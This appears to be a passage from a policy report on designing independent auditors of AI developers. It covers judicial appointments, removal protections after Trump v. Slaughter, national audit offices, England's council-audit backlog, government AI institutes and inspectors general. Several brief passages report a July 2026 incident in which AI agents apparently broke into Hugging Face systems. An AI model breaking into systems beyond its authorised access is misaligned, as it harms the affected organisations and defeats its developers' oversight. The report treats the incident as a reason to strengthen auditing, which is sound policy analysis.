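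The justices admitted that the question of public confidence somewhat troubled them. They warned the political branches not to use judges' reputation for neutrality as cover for their own work. This warning may be more relevant to the choice of an AI auditor than the court's decision. Judges have long experience with sentencing but almost none with monitoring AI agents, so a legislature that chose a serving judge as auditor would be choosing mainly for the judge's reputation.

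### The Australian test of compatibility

Australian courts start from a stricter rule. In the *Boilermakers' Case* of 1956, the High Court held that a federal court may not combine judicial power with unrelated functions. Governments got around this by appointing judges to posts as individuals instead of giving the work to the court, much as the New York judges had proposed in 1792. The High Court accepted such appointments provided the post was compatible with being a judge, as Chief Justice French and Justice Kiefel recount in its 2011 decision *Wainohu v New South Wales*.

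*Grollo v Palmer* (1995) put that condition into words. Federal judges who consented could issue warrants for phone tapping, much as Britain's Judicial Commissioners now approve them. The High Court held that a judge may take on such a task only by consent, and only if it is compatible with judicial office. A task could fail that requirement in three ways:

- It takes so much of the judge's time that he or she can no longer do the court's work.
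- It compromises the judge's ability to decide later cases with integrity.
- It damages public confidence in the judge or in the courts generally.

The court allowed judges to issue phone-tapping warrants. The majority thought that people whose calls the police wanted to intercept needed the protection of someone independent who was used to weighing evidence. They also thought that a judge who had issued a warrant could stay out of any related trial. Justice McHugh dissented because he thought hearing secret, one-sided applications drew judges too far into criminal investigation.

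The next year a judge's appointment failed the test. A property developer wanted a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Some women of the Ngarrindjeri people said the area had a spiritual importance known only to women, while other Ngarrindjeri women denied that this belief existed. Federal heritage law allowed the minister to protect the area only after considering a report from a person he had nominated. In January 1996 the government nominated Jane Mathews, a Federal Court judge, and the women who disputed the belief sued.

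In *Wilson v Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs*, the majority said a judge could do a job that was not closely connected with the work of the government or the legislature. If the job was closely connected, the law had to require the judge to act independently of any instruction, advice or wish from politicians. Even then, the job was incompatible with being a judge if it called for decisions on political grounds, meaning grounds that the law did not define.

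Mathews's job failed on several counts, according to *Dorothy Ann Wilson v Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs*, a case note in the *Melbourne University Law Review*. The minister could remove her, and nothing stopped her from writing the report to suit ministerial policy. She did not have to hold a hearing. She also had to weigh the interests of the Aboriginal applicants against those of people with property or money at stake, which the majority regarded as essentially political. Mathews could not grant or refuse protection herself, but the minister could not act without her report, so the majority considered her part of his decision. Justice Kirby disagreed.

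*Kartinyeri v Commonwealth* (1998), a later High Court of Australia case about the same bridge, records that the court declared the nomination ineffective on 6 September 1996, almost eight months after it was made. No report that Mathews wrote could then satisfy the law. An AI developer that disliked an audit would have the same reason to attack the auditor's appointment, which is an argument for settling the auditor's legal position before the audit starts.

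*Wilson* limits what the federal parliament can ask of federal judges. Carney, in *Wilson & Kable*, explains that a second 1996 ruling imposed a related limit on the Australian states. *Wainohu* shows how that limit works when a judge acts partly in secret. A New South Wales law allowed judges to declare a motorcycle club a criminal organisation. The judge did not have to give reasons and could rely on police intelligence that the club never saw. The declaration let the judge's own court restrict what individual members did. The High Court struck the law down. French and Kiefel objected that it used judges for a process that no court could properly adopt. An auditor of AI developers would also see material that the public cannot, so a judge in that role would need at least a duty to give reasons.

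Under these tests, a serving judge could probably check whether a developer's staff had followed a written release procedure, provided that the law defined the criteria and kept ministers out. Letting a judge decide whether a model's benefits justified its dangers would be much harder to defend, since no statute is likely to define the grounds precisely. Even if the role were lawful, a serving judge might not have time for it. One application in *Wainohu* came with 35 volumes of material, and a high-assurance audit of a developer would run for years.

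Some judges have thought such caution excessive. Gerard Brennan, then a Federal Court judge, argued in 1978 that the courts had to risk some public confidence or lose their relevance to the community. He was Chief Justice by the time of *Wilson* and joined the majority, so he evidently thought there were limits to the risk courts should take.

### Why a retired judge is easier to appoint

The problem in all these cases is that one person holds two offices. A former judge has no court work to neglect and will not have to hear a lawsuit against a company he or she audited. A political dispute over an audit would also do less harm to the courts, although the public may still think of the auditor as a judge.

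Retirement has to be complete, however. Many American federal judges take "senior status", which means a lighter caseload, but they are still judges, so the same objections apply. Some constitutions add their own rules. California's, for example, bars sitting judges from most other public posts.

A retired judge also gives up a judge's tenure. Congress can remove a serving federal judge only by impeachment, but a retired judge would have protection from removal only if Congress wrote it into the law that created the audit office. Congress now has much less power to do that than it had a year ago.

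### Who may dismiss a public auditor

The Comptroller General heads what is now the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The President appoints him for 15 years from a list that congressional leaders recommend, but only Congress can remove him. In 1985 Congress also required him to specify the spending cuts needed if the budget deficit passed a set ceiling, and required the President to carry them out.

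Mike Synar, a congressman who opposed the law, sued, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. The majority held that Congress may not keep the power to dismiss an officer who executes the laws, because the officer would then answer to Congress for work that belongs to the executive. Justice White, dissenting, thought it unrealistic to suppose that the remote threat of dismissal made the Comptroller General subservient to Congress. The Court could have struck down Congress's removal power, but it instead took away the Comptroller General's power over the cuts, and he went on auditing as before.

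*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It is probably the nearest American model for a body that would supervise private AI auditors. The board could fine a firm up to $15 million or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's five members and could dismiss them only for good cause. Everyone in the case assumed that the President also needed good cause to dismiss the SEC's commissioners.

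A small Nevada accounting firm sued after the board's inspectors criticised its work. The Court held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from dismissal violated the separation of powers. A President who thought the board was doing its job badly could not dismiss its members, and could not dismiss the commissioners merely for keeping them. The Court struck out the board members' protection but let the board continue operating.

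Congress had called the PCAOB a private nonprofit corporation, but both sides in the case agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. Lawmakers could not expect to avoid separation-of-powers rules just by setting up an AI audit board as a nonprofit.

### The 2026 ruling and how far it reaches

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Federal law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection the Supreme Court had upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

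She lost 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so officers who exercise it must answer to him, which they do only if he can dismiss them at will. The FTC exercised such power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own tribunal and suing for penalties. The majority overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision.

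CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the same protection covers the heads of more than two dozen agencies. The case concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the other agencies' protections as on precarious legal footing. It adds that the Court left open whether the President can directly dismiss inferior officers. Morrison was an inferior officer, and in 1988 the Court upheld a rule that the Attorney General could dismiss her only for good cause. An AI auditor appointed by the head of a department might claim the same protection, but could not rely on getting it.

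The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may be an exception. Ballotpedia reports that the Court voted five to four on the same day to keep Lisa Cook on the Fed's board while her lawsuit over the attempt to dismiss her continues. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The decision is little help on either reading to an AI audit office, which would have no comparable history.

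The most useful part of *Slaughter* for an auditor is a short passage on what the Court did not decide. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may help Congress to legislate. He wrote that Congress may have independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. An office that examined AI developers' records and reported to Congress might qualify.

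Parts of the opinion also support the other side. It describes both investigative and prosecutorial powers as quintessentially executive, and says that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An auditor with statutory power to demand records from OpenAI or Google seems to fit that description. The auditor could reply that congressional committees have long subpoenaed private companies to gather information for legislation, so compulsion alone does not make an inquiry executive. Such an office would have its best chance in court if it worked as the Comptroller General does, informing Congress and leaving enforcement to others. Congress would then have more influence over the office, making it dependent in a different way.

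None of these federal rulings decides how a state may organise its own government, so California could protect a state AI auditor from dismissal by the governor as far as the state constitution allows.

### Applying the rulings to an AI developer

Auditing a private company is constitutionally simpler than auditing a government department. When a judge or a legislature's auditor examines a ministry, one branch of government is checking another, and the ministry can object that the auditor is taking over its work. OpenAI and Anthropic have no constitutional powers to defend. An executive agency could also audit them without reviewing its own work, although the objection to self-review would partly apply if the government were also the developer's customer or investor.

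Companies have rights that ministries lack. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to search a workplace if the owner objects, although it has made exceptions for closely regulated businesses such as mines and gun dealers. A law on AI auditors would have to define what they may inspect and when, and developers that now give evaluators access by agreement might well contest it.

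Private auditors such as METR hold no public office, so the law on dismissing officials neither protects nor restricts them. Their protection from dismissal depends on their contracts and on who pays them. They would face closer constitutional scrutiny if a statute let them give binding orders to the companies they audit.

Most of the difficulties return if a public auditor can order a developer to halt a training run. Such an order would execute the law against a private party, so after *Slaughter* the President could almost certainly dismiss the head of a federal office that issued it. The power would also be a constitutional problem for a serving judge, because deciding whether to order a halt usually means weighing the danger against commercial losses and perhaps national security with few legal criteria, which is close to the balancing that disqualified Mathews.

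In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so the agency could not impose them through its own tribunal. Lawyers would disagree about how far this applies to a new AI statute, but a developer facing a large fine would certainly cite the ruling.

A certificate falls somewhere in between. Suppose the law lets a developer release a model only after an auditor certifies its safety procedures. The auditor gives no orders and imposes no penalties, but refusing to certify has much the same effect as a ban. *Wilson* suggests that courts would consider that effect, since Mathews's report was also only a precondition for someone else's decision.

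It is safer for the auditor to report and for someone else to act. A regulator could take the auditor's findings to court and ask for an order stopping the run. A serving judge would then decide a dispute between two parties on evidence, which is ordinary judicial work.

### The case for letting elected officials dismiss the auditor

Roberts's opinion contains a serious argument against protecting officials from dismissal. When officials answer to the President, voters know whom to blame for a bad decision and can vote that person out. He argues that officials whom the President cannot dismiss are still subject to politics and often end up more dependent on Congress. A protected auditor who wrongly stopped a major training run could cost a company a great deal of money and delay useful products, and voters could do nothing about it. Protection also makes it harder to remove an auditor who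 has grown too close to the industry.

According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Justice Sotomayor's dissent accuses the majority of upsetting more than a century of practice, going back to the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. There is also a more practical argument for protecting an auditor from dismissal. A President who wants American developers to stay ahead has a motive to dismiss an auditor who reports that they are ignoring their own safety rules, and the mass dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 shows that a President may be willing to remove such officials. If the auditor were dismissed, voters would know less about how well the President was handling AI and would find it harder to hold the President responsible. In that respect, a protected auditor helps the accountability that Roberts wants.

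This reply works well for an auditor who only reports, but it is weak for one who can halt a training run. Roberts's argument seems right in that case, because the public needs to be able to remove whoever makes the decision.

Lawmakers can also hold a protected auditor accountable by means other than dismissal. They can set a single fixed term, require published reasons, question the auditor in public hearings and change the law if they dislike the results. For agencies led by several people, the Congressional Research Service suggests rules that require a quorum, or a vote large enough to need support from both parties. It concedes that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. That could be a serious problem with AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff had six days between the second security alert and the first break-in at Hugging Face. If the auditor has to persuade an elected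 official or a court to order a halt, the law would need to require an answer within a day or two.

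## Public audit offices: courts of accounts and auditors general

Nearly every country has a supreme audit institution, the national body that audits the government's accounts, and most can criticise a ministry but not give it orders. They do not audit AI developers' safety records, because their mandates are generally limited to public money. But governments have spent more than two centuries working out how to employ auditors who are willing to embarrass them. A public auditor of AI developers would face a similar problem whenever ministers wanted their country's AI industry to do well.

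### Three ways to build an audit office

Audit offices come in three main types, though many countries mix them.

| | Judicial model | Westminster model | Collegiate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Cour des comptes, France | Comptroller and Auditor General, United Kingdom | European Court of Auditors, European Union |
| Who appoints | The President of the Republic appoints the head; the other members are career magistrates | The monarch, after a vote of the House of Commons on a candidate agreed between the Prime Minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee | The EU's governments together, each proposing one member |
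| Tenure | The government cannot remove the magistrates | One term of ten years | Six years, renewable |
| Who receives the reports | Parliament, the government and the public | Parliament | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU |
| Power to punish | Fines of up to six months' pay | None | None |

Napoleon founded France's Cour des comptes (court of accounts) in 1807. Auditing is its magistrates' normal work, so they avoid the main difficulty in the American and Australian cases, where a judge took on a second job that might conflict with the first. For most of its history the court held public accountants personally liable for money missing from their books. Since 2023 it has instead tried a wider range of officials for serious breaches of the financial rules that cause significant losses. It cannot try ministers or, with few exceptions, mayors, so it often cannot punish the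 person who made the decision. The court's judicial status also does not keep politics out of the appointment of its head. Pierre Moscovici, who became First President in 2020, was a former finance minister.

Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General runs the National Audit Office, which gives an opinion on about 400 sets of accounts a year, according to the office's *Spending watchdog reports financial audit insights across government*. The Comptroller cannot fine anyone. The pressure comes from the Public Accounts Committee, whose members use the office's reports to question senior civil servants in public. To appoint a Comptroller, the Prime Minister needs the agreement of the committee's chair, who is traditionally an opposition MP. The American Comptroller General works in much the same way. The Supreme Court took away that official's power over budget cuts in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

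The European Court of Auditors has no judicial powers, despite its name. Its 27 members share responsibility for its reports and pass suspected fraud to investigators. One poor appointment does less damage on a board than in an office with a single head. But a member who wants to be reappointed has a reason to stay on good terms with the government that decides whether to nominate them again. Britain avoids this problem by limiting its auditor general to a single ten-year term.

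Under the French model, an auditor could fine an AI developer's executive for signing a false safety record. This would require hearings, defence lawyers and appeals, and in the United States probably a jury. The other two models are cheaper and faster, but they work only if someone with power reads the reports.

### The Lima and Mexico declarations

The offices have their own international association, INTOSAI. Its Lima Declaration of 1977 holds that auditors can work objectively and effectively only if they are independent of the body they audit and protected against outside influence. It concedes that a state institution cannot be absolutely independent of the state, so it asks for as much independence as the work requires and wants the constitution to guarantee it. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 turned this into eight principles:

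- a legal framework that protects the office and works in practice
- secure tenure and legal immunity for its head and members
- a broad mandate, and full discretion in carrying it out
- unrestricted access to information
- a right and a duty to report
- freedom to decide what reports contain and when to publish them
- effective ways of following up recommendations
- control of its own money and management, with enough staff and funds

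METR's July investigation would fail several of these tests, since OpenAI controlled its scope, evidence and published text. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner would also fail some, because ministers control his budget and what he can publish.

Many national audit offices also lack full independence. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) cites a global stocktaking exercise that recorded a decline in their independence for the third time running, even though many countries had improved their laws. Common problems include tight budgets, limited access to information and political interference. Of the main factors that audit institutions said strengthened their independence, 58% were informal, such as professional norms and relationships with other institutions, though this self-reported figure is only a rough guide. OECD/IDI also found that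 attempts to weaken an audit office often begin with attacks on its credibility, so a reputation for good work offers some protection. A new AI audit office would start without that reputation and would depend more on legal safeguards.

### Whether the model makes a difference

If one of the three models worked much better than the others, countries that used it might have sounder public finances or less corruption. Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, looked for such differences across up to 40 countries. They compared audit offices' independence, mandate, record of implementation and organisational model with three groups of outcomes: fiscal policy, government effectiveness and corruption, and productivity. An earlier version, *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2007), used data from an INTOSAI survey of the early 1990s and an OECD and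 World Bank survey of 2003.

Blume and Voigt found no clear effect of how a country's audit office is organized, except that perceived corruption was significantly higher in countries whose office follows the court model.

Courts of accounts may be associated with more corruption without causing it. The model spread largely with French, Spanish and Portuguese law, often through colonial rule, and that history could affect corruption in many other ways. A country with a serious corruption problem may also prefer an auditor who can punish. The outcome measured is perceived corruption, which could rise when a court puts officials on trial and newspapers report it. With at most 40 countries, a statistical analysis can do little to separate these explanations.

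The lack of a clear effect elsewhere is also weak evidence that there is none, because a small sample can easily miss a moderate effect and surveys of formal arrangements may not capture the informal factors that the audit institutions thought important. Still, the study gives lawmakers a reason not to expect much from the choice of model alone.

There is stronger evidence that auditing itself can change behaviour. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before building started that auditors would certainly come and that the findings would be presented at a public village meeting.

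Olken measured the effect independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and his team collected local prices and wages. He then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit cut the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. Inviting more villagers to the projects' oversight meetings had little effect on average.

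Much of the money still went missing even when officials knew an audit was coming. The auditors mostly reported procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely justify a prosecution. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps because this was harder to call theft. The auditors came from a central government agency, so the experiment supports auditing by someone outside the village but does not show that the auditor must be independent of ministers.

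An AI developer is very different from a village road committee, but part of the result probably applies. Staff who know that an outsider will read every serious incident record have a reason to handle incidents better. But an auditor who reads only the paperwork will mostly find paperwork errors. The closest equivalent to digging up the road is to rerun a developer's tests or search the raw logs for incidents that nobody recorded.

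### How England's council audits fell behind

England is partly reversing a change to its system for auditing local councils because the results were bad. From 1983 the Audit Commission, a public body, appointed every council's auditor. According to *Administrative Paralysis*, by Brackley, Jose and colleagues, the commission's own staff carried out about 70% of the audits, private firms did the rest, and councils received more than 95% of their audits on time.

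Councils complained that the commission was bureaucratic and heavy-handed. In 2010 a new government announced that it would abolish the commission and create a market in audits, which it expected to save £50 million a year and later £100 million. Private firms took over all the audits in 2012/13, and the commission closed in 2015. Parliament let each council choose its own auditor or opt into a national scheme run by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a not-for-profit company that the councils' own association had set up. Of the 487 eligible bodies, 478 opted in, according to PSAA's *News release* (2020).

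The new system was cheaper for a while. Then the audits began to arrive late, as these figures show:

- For 2019/20, auditors missed an already extended deadline on 267 opinions, or 55% of the total, according to the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England 2020* (2021).
- For 2022/23, only 1% of local bodies published audited accounts on time.
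- By September 2023, 918 audit opinions were outstanding, according to MHCLG's *Local audit reform* (2024), a strategy from the ministry responsible for councils.

Some councils went without audited accounts for years while their finances collapsed. The ministry acknowledges that auditors warned about some councils, but that others with problems had no timely audit and that some audits missed vital issues. Because so many council accounts lacked assurance, the Comptroller and Auditor General declined to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole public sector for 2022/23 and 2023/24. *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps* (Eichler, 2026) reports that he did so again for 2024/25. According to the National Audit Office's *Step change needed in government financial management*, he had called English local audit "a cautionary tale" in a speech prepared for Parliament that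 February.

Ministers cleared most of the backlog by setting final dates for publication. Auditors who had not finished by then issued a disclaimer, a formal statement that they could not give an opinion. By the end of September 2025, auditors had delivered 435 of 460 opinions for 2023/24, according to PSAA's *October 2025 update* (2025). A delivered opinion may be a disclaimer, so this figure overstates the recovery.

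The government also decided to put a single public body in charge again, and the Local Audit Office opened on 1 December 2026. It will appoint and oversee the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and set their standards, taking on these duties in stages until April 2027 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). The minister can ask it to examine authorities whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate. A committee of MPs endorsed Bill Butler, the government's preferred candidate for chair (Eichler, 2026, *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair*). MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026) announces consultations until February 2027 on details that remain open, including new deadlines for accounts.

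### Appointment, fees or staff

The reform let councils choose their own auditors, but almost none did. A central body appointed nearly all the auditors both before and after the reform, so councils picking lenient auditors explains very little of the failure. The auditors' behaviour does not suggest leniency either, because the firms delayed signing accounts when these became riskier and more complex.

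According to a UK government policy paper, local audit fees fell by 40% while fees for auditing central government and large listed companies rose by 20%. In 2020 Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the local audit system for the government, judged that fees were at least 25% below what the work required. Low fees gave firms little reason to assign their best people to local audits, and Deloitte and BDO later left the market.

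The contracts also gave firms weak incentives to finish. Until 2023 firms invoiced councils every quarter, so a council could pay the whole fee before it received an opinion. Brackley and colleagues point out that under the newer contracts a firm collects the full fee once it has done 75% of the work.

Staffing explains at least as much as fees. The Audit Commission's own auditors had moved to private firms, and when PSAA sought bids for the five years from 2023/24, it could at first fill only 90% of the capacity it needed. It had no auditors of its own, so it paid what the firms asked. Official fees rose by 238% in one year. In an example PSAA published, 84% of the increase came from firms' higher prices and only a small part from extra work. The hourly rate for an audit director went from £165 to £414. Correcting a fee that is 25% too low takes a rise of only a third, so even allowing for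 inflation and new duties since 2020, councils seem to have paid heavily for the shortage.

Scotland and Wales kept public auditors. In Scotland, councils alternate between the public auditor and private firms, while in Wales the public auditor has done all council audits since 2020/21. By June 2024, auditors there had finished almost nine in ten of the 2022/23 audits, compared with 32% in England. For the 2021/22 accounts, the average delay was 296 days in England, 99 in Wales and 45 in Scotland. Brackley and colleagues note that England was already doing worse before the pandemic. They attribute the difference to public staff and central oversight, and want the Local Audit Office to employ its own auditors.

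The comparison supports them, but the countries differ in other ways. Scotland has 32 councils and Wales 22, against more than 300 in England, so their systems are easier to manage. The scope of the audits also differs. Redmond also found that six organisations shared oversight of local audit in England and none was in charge. The LGA, which represents English councils, warned the government that changing the structure would not be enough on its own.

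Low fees, too few qualified auditors and divided oversight therefore explain most of the backlog. Their effects are hard to separate because the same reform cut fees, moved public staff into private firms and divided oversight. The English case also doesn't show whether the way auditors are appointed affects their honesty, because appointment changed so little in practice. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested that question much more directly.

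A government that hired private evaluators to audit AI developers could end up in PSAA's position. Few organisations can do the work now, and several of them depend on the developers for access. A government with no auditors of its own would have to accept the evaluators' price and timetable or go without an audit.

### When a public body should do the audit itself

Governments leave some audits in high-risk industries to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does what in nine American auditing regimes for such industries. It divides each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors.

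Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were poorly understood, checking the company's claims was expensive, and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call such audits critical. Public bodies also tended to do more where a few companies dominated the industry. Private auditors can do the work more efficiently where there are many companies and the tests are standardised.

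Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into questions for policymakers, starting with whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor chosen by one should carry it out. If it is not, policymakers should ask who already has the staff, skill and access, or could build them most cheaply, and choose the kind of auditor accordingly.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle simpler tests, along with audits of security and company governance. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, though they call their estimates rough.

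The study describes how regimes are organised and does not measure how well they work. It assumes that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. That is plausible, but an industry's arrangements can also reflect history or lobbying.

Most of a continuing audit of internal safety records would count as a governance audit, so Stein and colleagues' scheme would give it to private firms. The July attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that assignment, because the important records were logs of agents breaking into computer systems. Criminals could use information in those logs, and few ordinary compliance auditors could interpret them. By the scheme's criteria, such an audit is critical. It would be sensible for public staff to read the serious alerts, incident logs and related security records, and for private firms to check routine matters such as whether the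 right people signed a release form.

The small number of developers makes this easier. England had to find auditors for hundreds of councils, but the United States has only about five leading AI developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with so few companies, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

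### What the government institutes can do now

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models and their safeguards. In 2025 it advertised more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, over four times that of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. It has no statutory right to a developer's models or records and works by agreement, which is a bigger obstacle to auditing than money. Its leaders also work for a minister and have none of the Comptroller's protection from dismissal.

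The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She questions its independence because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A body that companies regard as their contact in government would find it awkward to publish a damaging audit of them, though the description does not show that CAISI's tests are biased.

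In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. As Khan points out, the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The proposal also includes a yearly audit by a private firm that the developer hires. Khan objects that this audit would test compliance with the developer's own safety framework but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She proposes that developers file unredacted versions with a regulator and that someone else settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

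The European Commission already has legal powers of this kind. The EU's AI Act has set rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

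These powers are much stronger than any the British or American institute has, but they suit investigation better than continuous auditing. The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate risks large enough to affect the whole EU. The Act does not provide for anyone to work inside a developer and read alerts each week. Its duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so lawyers could argue about whether they would have covered the unreleased prototype in the July attack.

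The Commission is also not independent in the sense of the Mexico Declaration. It enforces the rules and helps write the guidance that explains them, while trying to build up Europe's AI industry. The European Court of Auditors could examine how well the Commission does this work, as the National Audit Office could with the British institute. These audits would not give the public auditor access to OpenAI's records, but they could reveal that the body responsible for reading them had too few staff or requested too little information.

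### What an AI audit office would need

A legislature that wanted a public auditor for AI developers could borrow most of the Westminster model. Members of the governing party and the opposition would agree on the head, who would serve one long term. The legislature would set the budget for several years at a time, so that a minister could not cut the budget to punish a critical report. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* would leave the head's protection from dismissal uncertain.

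The law would need to extend the auditor's right to information to private companies and to cover models that a developer uses only internally. The office, not the developer, should decide what to publish. Some material would help attackers, so the office could publish the report without it and send the full version to a small group of legislators with security clearance. A developer that objected to a passage could ask a court to rule on it.

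Recruiting staff may be the hardest part. Hatheway reports that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, at salaries that universities cannot match. A government office would have similar trouble competing. It could pay above normal civil service rates, as some regulators do, or borrow specialists from universities. It could also hire private evaluators for part of the work, as Scotland does with council audits. If it kept enough auditors of its own to take over when a firm withdrew or raised its price, it would avoid PSAA's weakness.

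Turning an existing institute into the auditor would save time, because it already has technical staff and working relationships with developers. But the British institute tests developers' safeguards and advises them on improvements, so as an auditor it could end up judging safeguards it had helped design. Developers might also share less with it voluntarily once its findings could embarrass them. A separate audit office could use the institute's test results without taking over its advisory work.

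The office would also need limits on its scope. MHCLG is now rebuilding part of what the Audit Commission did, but it still concludes that the commission became too expansive and lost the trust of the councils it oversaw. An AI auditor that kept adding new subjects to its inspections might give developers a good argument for abolishing it.

Finally, the law should state what happens when an audit is late. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model once the evaluator's deadline had passed, which rewards developers that supply their records slowly. English auditors met their final deadlines by issuing disclaimers, so councils had audit reports but no assurance about their money. For AI audits, the law could require the auditor to publish which records were missing and who was responsible for the delay. If the developer was at fault, the deadline could be extended by the length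 of the delay.

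## Officials stationed inside: inspectors general, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

An auditor who works inside an organisation does not have to wait for someone to send the records. The United States keeps officials permanently in government departments, large banks and nuclear power plants, where they work beside the staff but also answer to someone outside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cites bank examiners as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. The three arrangements differ in who pays the officials, how long they stay and who else reads their findings.

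| | Inspector general | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The agency under audit | A federal or state banking agency | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Usual limit on stay | None for most | About five years for the lead examiner at a large bank | Seven years at one plant |
| Source of money | Mostly Congress | Mostly fees from banks or the Federal Reserve's own income | Mostly fees that plant operators pay to the NRC |
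| Who else gets the findings | Congress and usually the public | The examiner's agency; the public rarely sees them | The NRC's regional office and the public |
| Power over the host | None | The agency can restrict business, remove managers and impose fines | The NRC can fine the operator or shut the plant |

### Inspectors general and their two readers

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after a series of frauds in federal programmes. The Act first covered 12 departments and agencies. There are now more than 70 inspectors general, each with a staff of auditors and investigators inside one agency. The agency head supervises the inspector general but normally cannot stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. At a few agencies, such as the Defense Department, the secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress.

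Every inspector general reports twice a year to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. If the inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head has only seven days to send the report on. Under a similar seven-day rule, an inspector inside MI5 could have told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner about its data failures months before MI5 did.

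The 1978 Act gave inspectors general access to all of their agency's records, but agencies disputed what "all" meant. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws kept grand jury evidence and wiretap material secret. The department's lawyers largely sided with the FBI in 2015. Congress settled the dispute the next year with a law that gives inspectors general access despite other laws, unless Congress expressly limits it. A law that gave an AI auditor access to "all records" could lead to the same dispute over trade secrets and customer data, so it should specify whether the right of access overrides confidentiality rules.

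An inspector general with access to the FBI's files found faults that judges had missed. The FBI applies to a secret court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and agents must keep a file that supports every factual claim in the application. In 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His auditors then picked 29 other applications to review. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in the other 25.

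The FBI had also been checking such files itself, but it told its field offices in advance which ones it would examine. The Justice Department later concluded that only two of the errors in the 29 applications were material and that neither made a warrant invalid, so most were probably minor. But the judges had approved the applications without seeing the supporting files, and only someone who could open those files was likely to find the errors.

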